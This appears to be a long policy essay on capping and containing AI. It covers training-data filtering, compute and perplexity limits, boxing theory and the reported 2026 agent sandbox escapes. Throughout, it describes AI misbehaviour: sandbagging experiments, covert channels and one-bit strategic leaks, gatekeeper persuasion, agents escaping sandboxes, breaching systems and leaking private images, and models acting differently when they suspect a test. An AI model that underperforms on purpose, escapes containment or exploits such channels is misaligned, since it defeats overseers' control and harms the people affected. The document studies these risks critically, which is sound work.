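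Even when filtering works, a model may be able to look up what it is missing. Suppose the battery laboratory picks a model whose training left out computer security, then gives the agent a web browser to find papers. The agent can now read a security guide, and the open-book results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that it could use what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can search for the information could have found it without the model. That is a reasonable reply when a knowledgeable person misuses a model, but less so when the user is a novice who can find a technical paper but not understand it. It does not apply to an agent acting for its own purposes. The laboratory could restrict the browser to a few scientific journals, but then the limit on the agent's ability would depend on a limit on its permissions.

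A model might also infer the missing facts from the data that remains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from harmless data. The protein study is mildly encouraging, because the models generally needed data from a family of viruses to do well on that family. But those models don't reason in steps as a language model can. Rathi and Radford see some benefit even if filtering fails in this way, because a model that has to reconstruct a subject will reason about it at length, which gives monitoring software more chance to detect it.

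### Sandbagging and the measurement of ability

A limit on a model's abilities is only as reliable as the measurement of those abilities. If the measurement is too low, the developer will believe the limit holds when it doesn't.

There are many ordinary ways to misjudge whether a model has an ability. Carlsmith mentions flawed tests, too little data to bring an ability out, and not knowing which abilities to look for. Proud and Fram found that models that failed one kind of question about a fact could still answer another kind correctly, so a developer who used only the first kind would have thought the fact was gone.

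Tests also become too easy as models improve, so AISI has been building harder security tests since 2023. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks. *How scary is Claude Mythos*, a guide to Anthropic's documents about the model, reports that Mythos Preview "saturates" the existing tests of offensive skill, meaning that it scores too close to the top for them to show how much more it might be able to do.

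A model might also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a common motive is to avoid extra oversight. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two experiments that produced the behaviour. In one, a model was told to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information, and it gave wrong answers to questions that it otherwise got right. In the other, a model had the goal of advancing mathematics and learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. Its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

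The first experiment shows only that a model can follow an instruction to fail convincingly. The second is more worrying because the model had to work out that a low score would serve its goal. But the experimenters supplied both the goal and the threat, so neither result shows how often a model would sandbag without such prompting.

Testers can look for sandbagging by asking the same kind of question under different descriptions. *Propensities Please* (2026) sets out a test that uses harmless questions and sometimes adds a note presenting them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. If the score drops when the note appears, the model is holding back. But a model that suspected a test in both conditions could do equally badly in each, and the comparison would not detect the sandbagging.

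Passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still have it. Developers can get stronger evidence by training the model on the task and watching how fast it improves, since a sudden jump suggests that the ability was already there. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that strong resistance to retraining is good evidence that a model really lacks the knowledge. The result from Rosati and colleagues weakens that argument, because a model can be slow to relearn something for other reasons.

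This gives filtering another advantage over unlearning. Carlsmith suggests predicting a model's abilities partly from its training data, which doesn't require the model to try its best. Even a model that fails a virology test on purpose can't change which virology papers its developers left out. The prediction can still be wrong. Someone who looked at GPT-2's English training data, for example, might have wrongly concluded that it knew no French.

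## Can developers and governments cap how capable AI becomes?

Filtering a model's training data can remove virology, but not the general competence that gives rise to skills such as hacking. The only way to limit those skills is to limit how capable the model becomes overall. Governments could cap the computation used in training, developers could agree on a ceiling for some measured score, or countries could ban superintelligence. Caps like these would probably slow AI progress, but those proposed so far would not stop it, because developers keep making models more capable in ways the caps don't cover.

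### Limits on training computation

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, and more operations generally produce a more capable model. Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) explains why this makes computing hardware attractive to regulators. The most capable models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which are scarce, expensive and very hard to manufacture, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily. An auditor can also count the computation these chips do with little ambiguity.

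However, developers keep finding better algorithms, which get more capability from the same number of operations. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate this gain at about sixfold a year. If that rate continues, a training run capped at 10^26 operations will, in two years, produce a model as capable as one that takes about 36 times as many operations today. Regulators would have to divide the cap by about 36 over those two years to keep capability from rising.

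| Years after the cap begins | What a run of 10^26 operations is worth, in operations at the starting efficiency | Cap that would hold capability still |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The table assumes that new algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many help less at small scales. A run at the lowered cap would then gain less than 36-fold, so the cap would not have to fall quite as far.

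Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A cap at 10^26 would not have stopped those models. However, a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that "most" may leave out the very strongest ones.

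The disclosure also affects laws that use computation as a threshold for extra duties, not as a cap. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. At sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms. If so, more capable AI will make a compute cap harder to maintain.

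### A ceiling measured in perplexity

OpenAI's leaders favour a different measure, perplexity. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises their two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

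Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in text it has not seen. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A model that gives two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because perplexity depends on the average of the logarithms of the probabilities. That average with its sign reversed is called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, and a lower number means better prediction.

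A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on operations, because a model still reaches it if a better pretraining algorithm achieves the same perplexity with a sixth of the computation. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of text, and that other methods mainly harness that intelligence.

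Pachocki also published OpenAI's own measurements. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, say they cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on text from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The amount of test text was small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts that it is.

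*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but admits not knowing what they will be. That is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithms are natural, as is usual. Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit and not cross it until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

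Altman and Brockman do not suggest a number for the first limit, or say who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is fair because the proposed threshold has no number and no one assigned to check compliance, though it is too harsh on the general idea of a threshold with a condition attached.

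### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards the model for good results on tasks such as coding and science problems.

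The best evidence for this objection comes from OpenAI's models. Faisal reports that Kaplan compared their losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of what finished models can do. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A ban on models with losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most.

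A comparison over a longer period supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came almost three years apart but differed little in pretraining, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from training after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason at length.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a perplexity cap would not prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov stresses is uncertain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies under a cap would also put more effort into improvements it didn't cover.

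One of Kaplan's objections is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that this kind of training brings its own alignment problems. A model that learns to maximise a reward may learn to please whatever awards it. The cap could therefore make models less capable than they would have been without it, but harder to trust.

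Companies might also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would catch that trick, but subtler ones might look like ordinary design choices.

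Perplexity per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. This problem seems fixable, since a third party could test every company's models on the same text and measure uncertainty per character. Larsen and colleagues expect that building a shared dataset would be fairly easy.

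Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the numbers. These measurements cover much more of what matters, but developers can obtain a capability score only once the model exists, and a model could lower its score by deliberately underperforming. Pretraining loss at least provides a warning before the later stages of training begin.

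Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still support a perplexity limit, preferably as part of a wider set of rules. They argue that missing half the progress makes the limit incomplete but not harmful, unless it displaces a better policy. That seems right for a first agreement between companies, as long as nobody mistakes the limit for a cap on capability.

### The case for restraint

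The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, wants to prohibit a runaway to superintelligence and regulate the powerful general systems that already exist.

A ban on superintelligence still needs a measurable limit. The term describes what a finished system can do, so a developer could build a superintelligent system before anyone had tested it. Aguirre therefore asks for definitions of prohibited work that are as precise as possible, with practical ways to verify and enforce them. This would probably mean a limit on computation, perplexity or a capability score, set well below the level that people fear, and the ban would have the weaknesses of whichever measure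 it used.

The basic argument for any of these limits is that safety research takes time. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next generation of AI safe, and that failing to do so could kill or disempower everyone. Having AI do the safety research would help, but the research would still take time. Carlsmith sees a strong case for at least "building the brakes", where governments and companies prepare the means to slow down in case the evidence gets worse.

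This argument assumes that losing control of AI is a realistic danger, and Carlsmith doesn't try to persuade readers who disagree. If the danger is realistic, the main difficulty is how to use the time gained by a delay. A total shutdown would stop much of the safety research that the delay was for, since that research needs capable models to study and work with. A useful limit has to hold back capability while allowing this research to continue.

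In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This reason for limits would apply even if alignment were completely solved.

### Verification, rivalry and lost benefits

If rivals can secretly break a limit on AI capability, only those who comply may fall behind. Aguirre proposes addressing this by building controls into AI chips. A chip could report its location, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a set amount of computation until a regulator renewed its licence. Many phones already contain similar security features, but the controls would not cover chips made without them.

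Better algorithms make limits on training computation harder to enforce. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, a run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 32,000 chips for three months. A run of 2.8 × 10^24 takes about 900 chips for the same period, which would be much easier to hide. The first post in *backslashN's Shortform* calls Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. A reply argues that the effect on such agreements depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities need, and estimates that reproducing Anthropic's strongest early-2026 models might still take about 10^26 operations even with the newest methods. Monitoring large clusters could therefore still delay the spread of those abilities, though for less time than its supporters had hoped.

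Even with good monitoring, each country might expect to gain by racing ahead. People often compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks the comparison may be too pessimistic and illustrates why with invented numbers. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

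Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and a world led by your country has a value of 100. If your rival rushes, rushing and winning is worth 50 to you, while letting the rival win is worth at most 40, assuming you don't prefer a world led by the rival. If your rival goes slowly, rushing is still worth 50, but going slowly is worth 90% of the value you place on a shared world, so it is better if you value that world above about 56. Each country then does best by matching the other, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. This makes an agreement easier to keep, because neither side gains by breaking it alone.

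The reassurance depends on both governments believing roughly these numbers. A government that thinks the risk of extinction is close to zero will rush whatever its rival does, and won't want an agreement. Carlsmith acknowledges this and is more optimistic about regulation within a country, where a government can bind every company at once.

Companies have already slowed down voluntarily for short periods. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in November. OpenAI said its pause set it back against competitors. A company can pause like this without falling behind only while it has a lead, so these cases show that companies can hold back for weeks but give little reason to expect them to do so for years.

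Delaying AI would also delay its benefits. OpenAI mentions faster scientific discovery and new treatments for disease, and some people would die waiting for those treatments. Carlsmith accepts this loss but still thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI considerably, because extinction would forfeit all the later benefits as well. The argument is strongest for a temporary limit, which would postpone most benefits rather than lose them.

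Larsen and colleagues warn that companies under a perplexity cap would keep discovering better algorithms without using them in their largest models. Capability could then jump if the cap ended suddenly, or if a thief passed the algorithms to someone outside the agreement. They argue that the delay is still worthwhile unless the harm from the later jump outweighs the time gained. They add that regulators could lift the cap gradually or also limit research on algorithms.

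Carlsmith worries most about who would gain power. An international body strong enough to stop every dangerous training run would be very powerful, and authoritarian states that ignored the rules could gain an advantage over states that followed them. Carlsmith allows that these drawbacks could outweigh the benefits of a particular scheme even if a serious risk of misalignment remained. Better algorithms make the problem worse, because inspectors who began with a few giant data centres would have to watch smaller and smaller ones each year to enforce the same limit on capability.

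## Can a capable AI be kept inside a closed environment?

A developer who can't limit an AI's capabilities can still try to confine it to a closed environment, an approach called boxing. Boxing looks workable for a system that has to send out very little information. It has worked poorly for the agents that companies are building now, which need many channels to the outside world to be useful. During 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly got out of their test environments.

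### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied this problem long before capable AI existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. A firm today faces this problem when it runs its payroll through tax software it did not write. Lampson wanted a method that would work for any program, however it behaved.

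Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. A program can store the data somewhere its owner will later look. It can misuse a legitimate channel, such as its bill. Even if the owner sees only the amount charged, the last two digits can take 100 values, enough to pass on between six and seven bits of somebody's salary. Or it can use a covert channel, which nobody intended for communication. For example, it can vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program on the same machine can read the variations as a code. He pointed out that a suitable code will get the message through however faint the effect is, though perhaps very slowly.

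Total isolation would prevent all of this, but Lampson called it "quite impractical", because a program that may not call any other program cannot even request a file from the operating system. His alternative lets the confined program call programs that the customer trusts, and call others only if they are confined in the same way. The customer also decides what goes into each remaining channel. For example, the customer calculates the bill, and the owner can only accept or refuse it.

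Finding all the channels is the hard part. Lampson doubted that anyone would have a rigorous way to do this for even a moderately complex system. If closing a channel takes too many resources, he suggested limiting how much information it can carry.

A program can also harm its customer by doing its job badly. He set that problem aside and saw no general technical solution to it, short of certifying the program itself. The battery laboratory's slanted Friday summary is this kind of harm, so even a perfect solution to the confinement problem would not prevent it.

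### Communicating with a boxed AI

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) applied Lampson's problem to superintelligence. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had considered confining advanced AI to a virtual world from which nothing could leak and concluded that this was impossible or at least pointless. An AI is useful to people only if they can at least observe it, and whatever they observe is information that has leaked out. A virtual world that nobody could observe might be perfectly safe, but it would be useless to the people outside.

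Chalmers argued that information must be kept from leaking in as well as out, because an AI that has read human writing can work out how to influence its keepers. Today's language models fail this condition from the start because they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Chalmers expected that a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed, but he still thought virtual worlds would give people time to study the earlier, weaker systems.

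If some communication is unavoidable, the keepers have to decide how much to allow. Yampolskiy proposed a scale of confinement levels, ranked by how tightly they limit what goes in and out. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes how he would use it. The keepers start at a strict level and watch the system for a set time. If nothing goes wrong, they reset it to its initial state and run it again one level down, repeating this until they reach the level they need. The reset stops the AI from carrying over what it has learned about the keepers. Lampson had likewise required a confined program to keep no memory between uses.

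This procedure catches an AI that misbehaves at the first opportunity, but it gives much less assurance about one that behaves well because it has not yet had a good opportunity to misbehave. For example, an agent that behaves well without an email account has not shown that it would use one properly.

In a strict form of containment, Yampolskiy would ask the AI only "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without it. His example is a scientist with two equally promising possible cures for cancer, each of which takes three years to test. If exactly one works, a scientist who picks at random finds it after three or six years, or four and a half on average. An honest AI that knows the answer reduces this to three years. Its reply is a single bit, which is too short to contain a persuasive argument. A hostile AI can name the wrong cure and make the search take six years, which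 is longer than the average but no longer than the search would take after an unlucky random choice.

The reasoning is sound for that example, but few important questions are that simple. Somebody has to establish beforehand that both options are harmless and about equally likely to work. The AI can't propose a third cure that nobody had thought of, which is the kind of help people would most want from a superintelligence. And if its answers kept turning out to be right, its keepers would be tempted to allow longer ones.

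Schroeder de Witt (2026) also argues, in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, that reducing the number of bits an agent can send may do little to reduce the harm it can cause. Unlike a badly written program, which leaks information by accident, a strategic agent can choose the most damaging fact and use the whole channel to send it. If the battery laboratory lets its agent publish only a weekly "pass" or "fail" for its equipment checks, a single result could be enough to tell a competitor whether the new electrolyte works. The agent and the competitor may not even need to agree on a code in advance if it is obvious to both which fact matters most.

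On this argument, a small leak guarantees small harm only if the sender is not strategic, the sender and receiver have no shared sense of what would be worth sending, or the channel is too narrow to carry even the most damaging fact. The last condition is easy to meet when the harm requires a lot of data, since a thief who received one bit a week would never finish copying a large model's parameters. It is very hard to meet when the harm depends on a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a named person has a particular disease.

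Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to get worse as AI becomes more capable, even though the people guarding it can use better AI too. Better monitoring helps the guards find and narrow channels, but better planning helps the agents do more with the channels that remain. This seems a stronger reason than the halting problem to think that containment gets harder with capability. The argument is conceptual, though, and the cited experiments on whether language models can coordinate in this way are partly preliminary. The argument also depends on there being a receiver on the outside who is willing to act on the message.

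### Requirements for a container, and what they cost

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, started from a more practical need. Developers will want to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks, before they know what it can do or what it is after. For this they need a container that does the following:

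- It blocks unintended inputs and outputs, including radio interference and deleted files still on the disk.
- It keeps the AI from altering the logs and debugging information that its developers rely on.
- It supports tripwires that the AI can neither remove nor study in detail.
- It makes every run repeatable, so that developers can reproduce odd behaviour and examine it.
- It lets them return the hardware to a clean state after a test.
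- It prevents experiments on shared hardware from communicating with one another.

Disconnecting the computer from every network, known as air-gapping, addresses only part of the first requirement. An air-gapped AI might still falsify its test results or leave something in the hardware for the next test.

Babcock and colleagues described how an AI could escape without wanting to. In their main example, an AI's only goal is a high score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. Bugs in the game allow higher scores than honest play does, and bugs in the software that runs the game might allow higher scores still. By exploiting these bugs to raise its score, the AI could end up loose on a server. This makes testing difficult, because a test that would reveal whether an AI is safe to test may itself be unsafe.

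In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), the same team of Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy sorted containers by how obstructive they are. The table follows their examples for each level.

| Level of containment | Burden on developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, like adopting a new software library | Virtual machines, network firewalls, software sandboxes |
| Medium | Noticeable, but costs stay within the same order of magnitude | Specialised hardware; outside supervisors who practise with drills; wiping what the AI has learned about its researchers between runs |
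| Heavy | Severe enough to hinder the research | A few yes-or-no answers; running the AI entirely on encrypted data; a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

The levels describe how burdensome containment is, which corresponds only roughly to how strong it is. Babcock and colleagues thought that only heavy containment should be trusted with a superintelligence, but that a company in a race would refuse it to avoid falling behind. A burdensome container can be less secure than a convenient one if researchers break something essential to get around an annoying restriction. Babcock and colleagues concluded that containment is a way to study AI safely while developing something better, but not a long-term solution.

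The light level of containment was already in doubt in 2017. Every major virtualisation or sandboxing product examined had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years, and people were still finding more. Ordinary virtual machines, which imitate a separate computer in software, no longer reliably contain the most cyber-capable models.

One proposed way to contain an AI is to nest several dissimilar barriers, with alarms between them. If each of three barriers had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all three would fail one time in a thousand. After a failed escape attempt, the alarms would also let the developers shut the AI down before it could build on its progress. But the failures are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same AI is working on every barrier, and an AI good enough to defeat one is more likely to defeat the next.

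Turchin (2021) proposed layering more than 50 measures, arranged like the defences of a nuclear power plant. He thought they might contain an AI of roughly human level, but not a superintelligence. In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a new hypervisor, the program that creates and runs virtual machines, for AI that could threaten humanity. They borrow some established techniques but argue that such AI also requires fundamentally new ways of isolating a program. Both are proposals, so they give no evidence of how well the finished systems would contain a capable AI.

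### The human gatekeeper

However good the barriers are, someone usually has the authority to open them, and an AI that can hold a conversation might persuade that person to let it out.

The best-known evidence comes from a game that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky devised. One person played an AI in a box, another played its gatekeeper, and they talked by text. Yudkowsky, as the AI, persuaded some gatekeepers to let him out even though this meant losing money. Babcock and colleagues report that other players later repeated the result, and infer that people should not hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AGI above some level of intelligence.

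The games show little more than that some people will give in. There were only a handful, the players were volunteers already interested in the subject, and they kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can examine what worked. Because nothing real was in the box, a gatekeeper enjoying the thought experiment may open it for reasons that would never persuade an engineer at work. Holding out against Yudkowsky is also no evidence that a gatekeeper could hold out against a superintelligence.

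Researchers have since measured how persuasive AI is, though on politics rather than escape. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. The experiments compared people's views after an AI had argued with them. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and choosing a better prompt made it up to 27% more so. Using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the person made less difference. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

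These are good experiments with a very large sample, but moving someone some points on a scale of political agreement is very different from persuading them to break a rule at work. The participants had no training and nothing to lose by changing their minds. The result about size is mildly reassuring for boxing, because it suggests that persuasiveness depends heavily on what developers train a model to do and doesn't simply rise with general capability. It would be rash to extend that to models far more capable than those tested.

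The number of gatekeepers probably matters more than how hard each one is to persuade. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of persuading any given member of staff. If 20 people can each open the box alone, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If two people must open it together, the chance that a given pair does so is 0.25%, assuming they decide independently. An argument that convinces one may well convince the other, so the real figure would be higher. Babcock and colleagues note that only a few people need to deal with a boxed AI directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them, although those few would face the AI's cleverest manipulation.

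An AI may not have to persuade anyone to let it out. Companies sell agents that read email, browse the web and change files because customers will pay for these abilities. Chalmers foresaw this when he remarked that many of the benefits of advanced AI may depend on giving it access to the world. The battery laboratory gave its AI such access when it asked for a weekly email.

### The escapes of 2026

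In July 2026, thousands of agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to stop it. *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (Campus Technology, 2026) adds that the agents had been working on a test of hacking skill and obtained the solutions from Hugging Face's systems.

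OpenAI says the agents were pursuing the goal of the test. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found three incidents involving its Claude models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic's models had also breached real systems during evaluations. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had goals of their own.

Both companies have a commercial interest in that explanation, since a model that cheats on a test sounds less alarming than one that wants to escape. The explanation is still plausible, and it closely matches the Super Mario example from ten years earlier. But it offers little reassurance about boxing, because a sandbox is supposed to hold regardless of why an agent tries to get out. These sandboxes failed against agents that, by the companies' own account, were only trying to do well on a test.

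In late July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. It also cited the hacking ability of Astra, an unreleased model that it said had played no part in the attack. Axios adds that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with much of its research on Astra and cybersecurity, until the work could meet a stricter security standard.

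More incidents came to light over the next two months. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports OpenAI issued under a new disclosure policy. By late September, Kahn writes, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of further cases in which agents under test took unauthorised actions on the internet. In some, attacks affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. One Australian case was a June breach of a Medicare data portal, which the government did not learn about until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

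All the incidents OpenAI had reported before 20 September happened before it tightened its sandboxes, so the new controls might have been working. On that date, an agent got out again. During a test of its ability to search for information, it sent questions to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the agent ran for 2.5 hours before anyone stopped it, and that American lawmakers were pressing for AI "kill switches".

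That agent appears to have done far less damage than the ones in July, but the case is more informative about containment because OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its controls. The company admitted to "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". It stopped running its most capable models and said that training would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and made further attempts of its own to break the system. Kahn also reports that Transluce, an independent research organisation, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the same weekend. OpenAI had not responded to that finding.

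These cases don't show how often containment fails, because nobody has published how many test runs stayed inside their sandboxes. The failure rate could be tiny. The sandboxes ran inside a company that was training and testing models on a huge scale, under the competitive pressure that Babcock and colleagues worried about, and their containment seems to have been mostly light. A computer in a sealed room with no network hardware would be much harder to escape, but it would also be a poor place to develop an agent whose job is to use the internet. The cases do show that convenient sandboxes stop being good enough before superintelligence arrives.

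### Stronger walls or a changed disposition

One set of results looks much more encouraging. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

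A more secure sandbox can't explain the fall if Anthropic tested each model in the same weakened one, as the comparison implies. The newer model, Mythos 5.2, probably didn't lack the skill either, since it is better at finding software flaws. The natural explanation is that Anthropic changed the model's disposition, so that it less often escapes when it can. In Bostrom's terms, this is a success for motivation selection.

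Good behaviour in a weak box is a real success, and it probably makes the model safer to use. But people want a box in case training has failed without their knowing it, and good behaviour in a weak box doesn't show whether a strong box would work. Training can also teach a model to behave well when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

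The remaining 3.1% also accumulates over repeated tasks. If an agent had that chance of crossing the line on each independent task, it would probably have done so at least once by the 23rd. The true rate should be lower, because real tasks will seldom be as tempting as scenarios Anthropic built to tempt the agent. But a company may run thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI was doing in July.

To test the sandbox rather than the model, a developer would keep the model fixed, direct it to escape, and measure how often it succeeded against each version of the sandbox. A well-behaved model is useful for this because it will use its skill to try to escape when instructed, even if it would not try otherwise. In September, OpenAI promised further attempts to break its own system, which are closer to this kind of test than Anthropic's percentages are.

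## Can the software around an AI be proved safe whatever the AI does?

Attacking a sandbox to test it reveals only the weaknesses the attacker finds, and a more capable agent might find others. A mathematical proof can cover every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers have recently proved such results about the software that carries out an agent's actions. The proofs hold however capable or hostile the AI is, but only for harms that can be defined precisely as forbidden actions, and only if the AI can act solely through that software.

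### Separating proposals from actions

A language model produces only text. When an agent sends an email, the model writes a request in a set format, and ordinary software reads it and sends the email. Developers can therefore let the model propose anything and have a separate program, called a guard, decide which proposals take effect. The laboratory's address list is a simple guard.

Operating systems have worked this way for decades. To write to the disk, a word processor must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks that the program has permission. Programmers use the same idea within a single application, where they call it privilege separation. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) gives the example of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. The part that handles data from the network, where attacks arrive, has few privileges and must send requests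 to a separate monitor that controls authentication. An attacker who takes over the exposed part doesn't gain the monitor's privileges.

The model is the exposed part of an agent because it reads web pages, papers and emails that anyone could have written. Fokou argues that safety instructions in a prompt can't replace the separation, because the model processes those instructions and an attacker's text the same way. A guard outside the model doesn't have this weakness. It can also be simple enough to prove how it behaves, which nobody can yet do for a large language model.

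### A daily spending limit

Suppose the battery laboratory wants to let its agent spend at most $100 a day on supplies. To pay for something, the agent sends the guard an amount, which must be a positive whole number of cents. The guard keeps a running total that starts each day at zero. If the payment would take the total above $100, the guard refuses it and leaves the total unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the payment and adds the amount to the total.

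| Request | Total if the guard pays | Decision | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $60 | Pays | $60 |
| $30 | $90 | Pays | $90 |
| $20 | $110 | Refuses | $90 |
| $10 | $100 | Pays | $100 |
| $0.01 | $100.01 | Refuses | $100 |

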